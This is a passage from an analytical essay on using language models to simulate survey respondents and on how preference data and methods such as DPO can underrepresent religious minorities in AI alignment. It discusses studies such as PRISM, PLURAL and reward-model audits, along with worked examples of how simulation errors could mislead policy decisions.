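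The non-Western cases come from the United Nations. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) presented two simulated people: Amina, a refugee in Chad's Metche camp, and Abdalla, a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, an armed group in Sudan. A class at United Nations University built Amina as an experiment, according to 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*. The university, which published the study, reports that Amina answered 80% of survey questions on nutrition, aid and conflict correctly. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess would have been right, and a single character cannot show how much refugees disagree.

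A larger test, SimulacraBench, began in August 2026. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues describe it in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* as a competition run by the UN's refugee agency, UNICEF, the World Bank, the UN Behavioural Science Group and Stanford. Teams build systems to predict answers to four unpublished survey programmes covering tens of thousands of people in 15 countries. The organisers run the teams' code on secure computers, so no team sees the answers and no model can have memorised them. The organisers' examples of possible uses include youth employment, vaccination and refugees' plans to return home, but not religious belief.

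### From a wrong estimate to a wrong decision

A government may want to know which group most strongly opposes a policy so that it can consult that group first. Chen and colleagues, who found that models exaggerate differences between groups, also calculated how often this would mislead someone making such a choice. For each question, they compared groups by the share of members who answered at the high end of the scale. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group. They then calculated three quantities:

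- Gap inflation is the simulated gap divided by the real gap.
- The wrong-target rate is how often the simulation puts a different group at the top from the real survey.
- The spurious-split rate is how often real groups differ by no more than 10 percentage points but simulated groups differ by at least 25.

The rates count each question once for every characteristic used to divide people, such as education or age.

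| Single-answer prompts | American questions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap inflation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Typical gap inflation, range of four models | 1.3 to 4.1 times | 2.0 to 4.7 times |
| Wrong-target rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 72% |

On the World Values Survey, the spurious-split rate was 28% for Sonnet and 41% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B. On a question about whether the government or people themselves should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but Sonnet's simulated people differed by 74.

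The small simulated samples probably account for part of these errors, and they also complicate the stereotyping index. Suppose 90 people, about as many as the models simulated for each World Values Survey question, are split into three equal groups, with half of each group in favour. Even a perfect simulation would typically show a gap of about 15 points by chance, and a gap of 25 or more about one time in eight. The problem is worse for countries, because most have only one or two simulated people, so the highest country will almost certainly be at 100% and the lowest at 0%. But chance cannot explain the 74-point gap on government responsibility, because its margin of error runs from 60 to 86.

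The wrong-target rate should also be compared with chance. A random pick would be wrong half the time between men and women, and six times in seven among the seven American political categories. Sonnet's 50% on the American questions is therefore probably better than chance, but still a poor basis for a decision. The rate counts every wrong pick equally, even when the two groups are at 41% and 40% and confusing them would do little harm.

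### A consultation on marriage law

Chen and colleagues did not test whether errors of this kind also affect religious groups, but an invented example shows what could happen if they do. Suppose a country plans to replace its separate religious marriage laws with a single civil law. Its population has four groups of equal size, and the ministry simulates their views instead of asking them.

| Group | Really oppose the law | Oppose it in the simulation |
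|---|---|---|
| Christians | 52% | 52% |
| Muslims | 48% | 66% |
| Buddhists | 46% | 42% |
| No religion | 42% | 36% |
| Whole country | 47% | 49% |

The simulation shows a gap of 30 points when the real one is 10. It also wrongly shows Muslims, rather than Christians, as the strongest opponents, and it meets the definition of a spurious split. The ministry might negotiate exemptions with Muslim organisations, overlook Christians, and announce that the law divides the country by religion. That announcement could create hostility between the groups. Checking only the national figure would miss these errors, because that figure is off by just 2 points.

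Using the method more often would not solve the problem. Random errors tend to cancel out over many decisions, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, errors that nearly always exaggerate differences do not.

### When a rough estimate might be better than none

Supporters of simulation can reply that a ministry without a survey still has to decide, and may otherwise rely on officials' hunches or on whichever groups lobby hardest, so a simulation only has to be better than those. Real surveys are also becoming harder to run. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. MacLennan and colleagues note that in humanitarian crises, people hang up, skip questions or disappear between rounds, and that the hardest people to reach are often those whose needs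 matter most.

Surveys can also endanger respondents, for example by asking about leaving Islam in a country where that is a crime. Some uses of simulated respondents carry little risk, such as finding confusing questions before a survey begins or choosing which questions to keep in a short phone interview.

Some results are encouraging. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports that research led by the London School of Economics and New York University found that a simulated audience's answers closely matched those of human panels. The research compared the simulated audience with seven online sampling services and 7,755 British participants. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 US Senate races in 2026, simulated data typically missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3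 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages.

Both results come from countries that pollsters survey constantly. Experiments by Morris and colleagues, also for the survey company Verasight, suggest that simulations are more accurate on questions that are polled often. Their most elaborate system took 1,000 people from US census data, estimated their political attitudes from about 15,000 real interviews, and had GPT-5.4 give the probability of each answer. It was off by 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 on voting for Congress, two of the most polled questions in the country, but by 11.0 on the federal budget and 12.8 on whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela. Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells surveys of real people. But Gallup, which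 is developing the simulation method, also reports its best early results on familiar topics.

Morris and colleagues could identify the bad estimates because they had real answers to compare them with. No such answers exist for a religious minority that pollsters have never surveyed, and a model has probably seen little text about that group's opinions. Simulation is therefore most needed where its errors are likely to be large and hardest to detect. A pilot survey could correct the estimate, but anyone who can run a pilot can also run at least a small real survey.

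A rough estimate is also useful only if people know how rough it is. MacLennan and colleagues, who hope the method will work, warn that a confident but wrong simulation "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number". A ministry that knows it has no data on Muslim opinion may visit mosques, delay the law or promise to review it after a year, but it may see no need to do so if it has been given a figure of 66%.

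Their competition tries to address this by rewarding systems whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that answers given a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time. Good results would support using the winning systems to simulate similar groups in similar places. They would be weaker evidence for a group that no survey has reached, because someone would still have to judge whether it was similar enough to the groups tested. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) find little consensus among researchers on what would show that simulated answers are valid for studying people.

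### Two checks that need little human data

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose two checks that an organisation can run before it pays for a large survey. The first is logical. If a model says that men rate the harm of a false claim at 2 out of 6 and women at 4, it cannot consistently say that the average person rates it at 5. The average must satisfy:

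Average rating = q × men's rating + (1 − q) × women's rating

Here q is the share of men in the population, so it must lie between 0 and 1. In the weak version of the test, q may differ from claim to claim. In the strong version, one value must fit every claim on a topic, because the share of men does not depend on the claim.

The second check compares the model's answers with what informed people expect. For example, simulated men and women should agree that "a circle is round" is harmless but differ on claims about abortion. If those people are unsure what to expect, a small survey can replace their expectations.

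Neumann and colleagues ran the checks on nine models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and none passed both. They reported the logical test for 96 combinations of model, prompt and topic, using four divisive topics. Only 12 combinations passed the weak version when it required the average to fall between the two groups for at least 80% of claims. The strong version had 19 passes, even though any ratings that truly satisfy it must also satisfy the weak one. Some of those passes probably reflect noisy answers. In a few cases, the test could not rule out any value of q.

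In the second check, seven of the nine models gave men and women different ratings on the obvious statements, though some differences were tiny, such as GPT-4.1's 0.12 points on the six-point scale. GPT-4, GPT-5-mini and Mistral Large showed no clear difference on abortion. Compared with a small human sample, GPT-5-mini understated the difference between women and men on abortion claims by 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues found the opposite error, so a ministry cannot assume that a simulation exaggerates the differences between groups and shrink them to compensate. If the marriage law divided religious groups, a model might still show them agreeing.

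The logical check would suit a religious consultation well, because a census often gives the size of each group. In the marriage example, the four groups are equal in size, so their simulated average must be 49%. If the model put national opposition at 70% when asked about the whole country, at least one of its figures would be wrong, since no group is above 66%. But a simulation can pass this check and still be misleading, as the simulated figures in the table are.

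Checking a model against expectations is riskier for religion, because an official may hold the same stereotype that the model reproduces. An official who assumes that Taiwanese people with no religion reject the supernatural would judge a model wrong for correctly showing that most of them believe in deities or spirits. People from the groups concerned would need to help set the expectations.

### Being wrong and not asking

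Even accurate simulated consultation is open to the objection that nobody asked the people affected. For much the same reason, a perfect election forecast would not entitle the predicted winner to take office without a vote. Suppose a future model gave the right figures for the marriage law (52%, 48%, 46% and 42%). The ministry would know what share of each group opposed the law, but those people might not know it was under discussion. They could not demand a change, withdraw their answers, or reconsider after hearing from their neighbours. Even if the model also predicted every argument they would make, they would not have made those arguments to anyone who had to reply.

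Critics sometimes conflate two objections to simulated publics, that they are inaccurate and that they lack democratic legitimacy. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that a poll collects new data about what people think, while a simulation only processes what the model already has. That is mainly a concern about accuracy, and it would weaken if simulations reliably predicted new opinions. Verian, a social research company, argues that democratic legitimacy requires real voices. The Collective Intelligence Project is developing a test of whether models can predict the full spread of a group's opinions. eWEEK notes that the test does not settle whether governments should use such predictions.

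An ordinary poll of 1,000 people also leaves out almost everyone, so the second objection cannot rule out every use of simulation without also ruling out reliance on polls. But the people in a poll speak for themselves, and a random sample gives everyone a chance of being included. How much this difference matters depends on the use. Nobody has a right to be consulted about a draft questionnaire, but replacing a legally required public hearing with a simulation would deprive people of a chance to speak that they are entitled to.

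Hearings don't guarantee an accurate estimate of public opinion either, because the most organised groups often dominate them. A ministry could use a survey to estimate how many people oppose the marriage law and hold hearings to let them argue against it. The hearings may matter more for a small religious minority, because its members barely affect even an accurate national percentage, but one of them may point out a problem that leads to a change in the law.

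## Whose beliefs enter alignment feedback

Members of the public also influence AI systems during training, usually without being asked what they believe. Developers show them two replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Post-training uses these records, called preference data, to make an assistant give more replies of the preferred kind. If most raters prefer answers that treat death as the end, the assistant may learn to give such answers to everyone, including Hindus and Muslims who were not consulted.

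A group can lose its influence if developers recruit few of its members as raters, simulate them badly, or leave out the questions on which the group differs from others. Training can also average away the ratings its members do give, even if the sample of raters is perfectly representative.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks what happens after death. Reply A says that the soul lives on, and reply B says that nothing does. In one common method, developers first train a reward model, which gives every reply a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to people's choices:

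P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula but calculates each reply's score from the assistant itself:

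r = β × ln(probability of the reply after training / probability before training)

Each time a rater prefers A to B, training raises the probability of A relative to B. The number β sets how strongly the method limits changes to the model.

### How a 70/30 split disappears

If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores A higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. Nothing is lost at this stage, because the gap between the scores records the split. The loss occurs when the assistant learns from the scores. If it was equally likely to give either reply at first, both methods aim for the same result:

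Odds of A over B = (70/30)^(1/β)

| β | Odds of A over B | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% |

A common choice of β for DPO is 0.1, at which even a 55/45 split among raters would become 88/12 in the model's answers. Real training usually stops before reaching these figures, and what the model learns from other prompts also affects its answers. But whenever β is below 1, the training target is a larger majority than the raters' own.

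Some shortcuts remove the minority's preferences even faster. If developers collect several ratings of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, they discard the other 30 raters' choices before training begins. Developers can also have a model write 16 replies and show the user only the one with the highest score. Since A always scores higher than B, the user would see B only if all 16 replies were B, a 1 in 65,536 chance when the model is equally likely to write either.

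The formula also does not include who made each choice. If the 70 raters were Christians and the 30 were atheists, the model would learn that A is the better reply without learning that Christians prefer it.

### Who the raters are

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to collect ratings from a wider range of people. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants wrote their own prompts, many about their values or controversial subjects, and rated replies from 21 models. PRISM links every rating to a profile that includes the rater's religion, which most preference datasets don't record.

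*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reports the religious breakdown. The world estimates below come from *The religion problem in AI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good.

| Religion | PRISM raters | World population |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 32.5% | 29.8% |
| Muslim | 2.1% | 22.6% |
| Hindu | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Buddhist | 0.8% | 6.3% |
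| None, atheist or agnostic | 55.5% | about 15% |

PRISM includes 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus, while a sample of the same size in proportion to the world's population would have included about 340 Muslims and 218 Hindus. Researchers could give the five Hindus more weight, but each would have to count as more than 40 people, and five people recruited in English could not represent Hinduism.

People born in the United States or the United Kingdom make up 42% of the raters, partly because the researchers wanted representative samples of those two countries. Only 60 raters were born in Asia and 118 in Africa. Of the 49 African-born people who returned for the follow-up, 47 were from South Africa, so few of the Christians can be from Nigeria or Ethiopia, even though the overall Christian share looks about right.

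The later Community Alignment dataset has 3,500 raters in five countries, including India and Brazil, and covers several languages. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Indian raters alone supplied about 54,000 comparisons on prompts they wrote themselves. The dataset must therefore represent Indian preferences much better than PRISM does, though *PLURAL* gives no breakdown by religion. The five countries also exclude most of the places where Muslims and Buddhists live.

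A rater's choice can also have little to do with belief. In the PRISM-X experiment, 530 of the original raters compared four versions of Llama 3, and every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. If the more religious of two replies is also longer, a rater may choose it for its length, regardless of their own religion.

### Simulated raters

Developers who cannot recruit enough people sometimes have a language model choose between replies instead. Kirk and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. They gave it each participant's demographics, the participant's own description of their values, and their four conversations, then asked it to rank the models as that person would.

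The simulated raters ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones, except that they swapped the top two. They picked a person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In 69% of cases, people's own rankings agreed with the ratings they had just given, so a higher score was possible. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models, it picked the person's favourite only 32% of the time. Its conversations also covered different topics from the real ones and were much more similar to one another.

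A developer could perhaps use such simulated raters to find out which of four models most people like. They are a poor source of a minority's preferences, because the simulation can rank the models correctly overall even if it is wrong about most people in that minority. The experiment could not test this for Muslims or Hindus, because the returning participants included only eight Muslims and two Hindus.

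It also tested training on each person's own ratings to avoid averaging across people. This version scored only 1.5 points higher out of 100 than one trained on everybody's ratings together. Most people may want much the same from a chatbot, or a few dozen ratings may be too few to learn one person's views. In either case, the raters were mostly Western and non-religious, so the average result is weak evidence that religious differences do not matter.

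### Turning survey answers into preference data

In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues instead started with real survey answers and had language models invent only the comparisons. The answers came from the joint EVS/WVS dataset, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. They drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, including India, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe, and matched each sample to the national population by sex, age and education.

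For each person and each group of related questions, GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek-V3.2 received the person's profile and answers and wrote five everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma came with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. A second prompt expanded both replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. In one example, an Indian rice farmer over 60 asks whether to switch to a crop that needs less water. The preferred reply says he should, for the sake of the village, and the other defends his family's tradition.

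The paper reports a total of about 500,000 examples, all in English. The procedure it describes would produce 410,000, with five examples for each of 41 groups of questions for each of 2,000 people.

The researchers first checked whether the examples preserved the differences between people. A simple program correctly identified a respondent's country, out of five, 78% of the time using the examples, compared with 89% using the original answers and 20% by chance. The examples also preserved almost all of the variety within each country.

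They then used DPO, with β at 0.1, to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The versions answered 900 dilemmas from a benchmark based on GLOBE, a study of cultural values such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's published scores. Training reduced the average error least for Japan, by 15.7%, and most for India, by 27.7% (from 1.30 points to 0.94). Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

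It is unclear how much of this improvement is specific to each country. The real countries' scores differ by an average of 0.49 points, but the five trained models' scores differed by only 0.09, or 18% of the real distance. Much of the gain may therefore come from a change that all five models shared. Testing the Indian model against Japan's scores would show how much. Training on only the preferred replies kept up to 30% of the real distance, so DPO seems responsible for some of the narrowing.

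Human judges gave the method moderate support. The researchers asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. Judges chose the trained model over the untrained one 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. They chose it over a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The judges saw only the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, and most of the Indian judges were men under 30.

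None of these tests measures how faithfully models simulate religious beliefs. GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, and none of its nine dimensions is about religion. The human judges reported what was typical of their country, so an Indian Muslim answering correctly would often have had to choose the reply that suited Hindus. The sampling also did not account for religion, so a faith with 2% of a country's population has a 13% chance of having no members in a sample of 100.

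### What happens to belief in God

PLURAL leaves out 18 of the surveys' 59 groups of questions. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the groups using the psychologist Milton Rokeach's categories. They kept prescriptive beliefs, about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped descriptive beliefs, such as whether elections are fair, and "primitive" beliefs. The main text's example of a primitive belief is how often someone attends religious services.

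The appendix defines primitive beliefs as faith-based truths about the self and the universe that people hold with absolute certainty, whatever the evidence. Its example is belief in God, so the question about God is excluded. The appendix does not mention the afterlife, but belief in heaven or hell also fits the definition, so questions about it were presumably excluded too. The definition suits the surveys badly, because many people who say they believe in God are not certain.

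The researchers leave such beliefs out because they do not specify what an AI should recommend in a dilemma. Leaving them out also avoids training chatbots to handle questions about God poorly. Among Japanese adults, 42% believe in God. If everyone else preferred a reply denying that God exists, DPO at β = 0.1 would push a Japanese assistant towards affirming God's existence in only 4% of its answers, while an Indian assistant would affirm it almost every time.

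Some questions about religion probably remain in the data, because the paper gives two sets of survey questions as examples of what it keeps, and both include religion. One set covers the importance of religion, family, work and leisure, and the other lists religious faith among the qualities that children might learn at home. The paper also keeps moral questions, including whether bribery is justifiable.

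The feedback omits the connection between a moral view and the belief behind it. For example, a Brazilian Catholic might oppose divorce on religious grounds. The language model that writes her preferred reply is given her answer but not her reason, and the profiles printed in the paper do not list religion. An assistant trained on these replies could therefore learn to express her view but justify it with someone else's reasons.

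The loss would be larger for a Taiwanese user who asks whether to pay for temple rites for a dead father. A model could learn from PLURAL that children owe their parents respect, but it could not learn that many people think the rites help the father himself.

### What reward models favour

Reward models can also be audited directly, by comparing the scores they give to survey answers with what people answered. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this with seven open reward models, all run in 2024 and now old: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant. For each of 493 questions from the same American polls that Santurkar and colleagues used, Elle converted the scores for the possible answers into percentages to compare them with the answers of 60 groups.

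How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the seven models' rankings of groups from best to worst matched were largely similar. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.67 for the 12 religious categories, which included Protestant, Hindu and atheist, compared with 0.91 for income groups and only 0.30 for ethnic groups. People from the American South with little formal education were among the best matched, while some religious groups consistently ranked below people on low incomes.

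Elle concludes that reward models share social biases, which assistants trained on them could inherit. But the reward models may agree on which groups they are closest to because their scores barely differ between answers. Such models would seem closest to the groups with the most evenly spread opinions, as did the near-random language models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, without favouring anyone's beliefs.

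Elle added one of three kinds of text before each question, such as an instruction to answer as if one's present religion were Hindu. The added text had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it. This is not very surprising, because reward models are trained to score an assistant's replies, not to play a role. Still, it means a developer cannot rely on one sentence in a prompt to make a reward model represent Hindus.

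In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in ten languages. Each model had to pick the culturally appropriate reply from four, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-235B did best with 76.5%, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%. Both are general language models acting as judges. Values, tested with questions from the World Values Survey, were the hardest of the four subjects. Weaker models' judgments often depended more on the language of a reply, or on an explicit mention of the culture, than on the reply's cultural content.

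That benchmark treats one reply as correct for each culture, which works for table manners but not for a moral question that divides the population. If 70% of the population holds one view on such a question, a reward model with a perfect score might only have learned to prefer that view.

### Reward models for single countries

If one reward model cannot serve everyone, developers could train several. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (June 2026) trained a separate model for each of seven countries, starting from an older OpenAssistant model and the newer Tülu 3 8B. They used PRISM data but left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they took them to represent majority opinion. Only seven other countries had more than 20 raters: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. None has a Muslim,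 Hindu or Buddhist majority.

Their method uses a general-purpose reward model as the mainstream view. It discards many of the comparisons on which a country's raters agree with that model, because these teach little about the country. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight:

Weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((general score of preferred reply − general score of rejected reply) / β)

Here β controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. With β at 1, a comparison gets full weight if the general model scores the rater's preferred reply higher than the other. The weight drops to 0.37 if the model scores the preferred reply one point lower, and to 0.05 if three points lower. Suppose a Mexican rater prefers advice to speak to a priest, and the general model scores it three points below a reply that recommends therapy. Twenty such ratings would together count as much as one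 with full weight.

Oh and colleagues defend this on the grounds that strong disagreement may come from a rater's mistake or a harmful preference. But it may also come from a sincere religious conviction that the general model's raters did not share, and the formula treats all these cases the same way.

The gains were modest. The table shows how often the models picked the reply that a country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries.

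| OpenAssistant model | All comparisons | Comparisons where raters disagreed with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| Trained on all the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Trained only on disagreements, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| New method, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The new method did best overall but still matched the general model's choice in more than 70% of disagreements. For Tülu 3, the best version scored 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training on the country's ratings. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country, and that models trained on English ratings may not reflect what people in Chile or Mexico prefer in Spanish.

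### Three kinds of pluralism

These methods are based on the assumption that a model should represent many groups, but they don't define what that means. Oh and colleagues summarise three meanings that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. An Overton-pluralistic model presents a range of views in one reply, a steerable model adopts a particular view when asked, and a distributional model gives each answer about as often as a given population does.

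Under Overton pluralism, a model asked about life after death would describe rebirth, resurrection and the view that death is the end. This suits a curious user, but someone has to decide which views to include, and small faiths are easy to leave out. A steerable model could explain death to a Sikh in Sikh terms if it has information about the user's religion and has learned enough about Sikhism.

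Distributional pluralism is the right aim for simulated respondents but a strange one for an assistant, because in a population split 70/30, a random three in ten users would get the minority's answer, whatever they believed. An assistant should usually describe both views or follow the user's, but a model can learn this from preference data only if raters are shown such replies.

### Alignment with a religious majority

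*The religion problem in AI alignment*, written by an atheist, argues that much of the work of fitting AI systems to human values must concern religious values, because more than 80% of people are religious to some degree and their religion shapes their most important values. Religion is also unlikely to fade soon, since many of the fastest-growing countries are very religious. The essay raises a further problem that no dataset could solve. A devout Christian may want to reach heaven above all else, but no one can collect ratings from people after they die.

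The choice of raters determines whose judgments a model learns from preference data. One commenter argued that most alignment research would look the same if researchers took religion seriously, because it studies how to understand and control AI systems, whatever people want from them. That is a fair point about research on a model's internal workings, but it does not apply to preference data.

A more serious objection is that religions contradict each other, so no model can align with all of them. Even members of one religion disagree, and another commenter, a Christian, cited a Pew finding that only 44% of American Christians think people who do not believe in God cannot go to heaven. But secular values conflict too, and a model that leaves religion out is not neutral, because it favours people who want religion left out. Steerable models can avoid many of these conflicts by helping a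 Muslim and a Hindu each live by their own faith, but a developer may still need one rule for everyone on some questions, such as whether an assistant will draw the Prophet Muhammad.

Defenders of secular defaults can also say that a model can represent a belief without endorsing it. It can explain karma accurately, or simulate a believer, without telling every user that karma is real. This is a good reason not to train belief in God into a model's default answers. The distinction is harder to apply to advice, because a reply to someone who asks whether to divorce must give some considerations more weight than others. PLURAL's prompts told the language models to "take sides", so training on their replies teaches a model to recommend things, not just to describe what people in a country think. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the replies include arguments for bribery, or for giving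 men more right to a job than women, where a respondent's answers pointed that way.

The strongest objection is that factual and moral claims need different treatment. People's wishes clearly matter to how an assistant should talk to them about a funeral, but a vote among raters cannot establish whether there is an afterlife. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai worries that an AI that simply adopts religious values might lock people into their current beliefs because they seem to value faith. Dai would prefer an AI that helps people reason well, even if they give up their religion as a result. The author answers that this would be an attempt to improve people's values rather than align with them, and that in practice it could become indoctrination by whoever controls the AI. Dai shares that fear and says that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough to build such a system.

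For many believers, however, the moral claim depends on the factual one. A Catholic who rejects divorce because she believes marriage is permanent in the eyes of God would not recognise her view in a dataset that recorded the rule but left out her belief about God. An assistant could connect the two claims by explaining what follows if her Church is right about marriage, without saying whether it is. To train a model to reply this way, developers would need raters who hold the belief and can tell whether the model represents it accurately.
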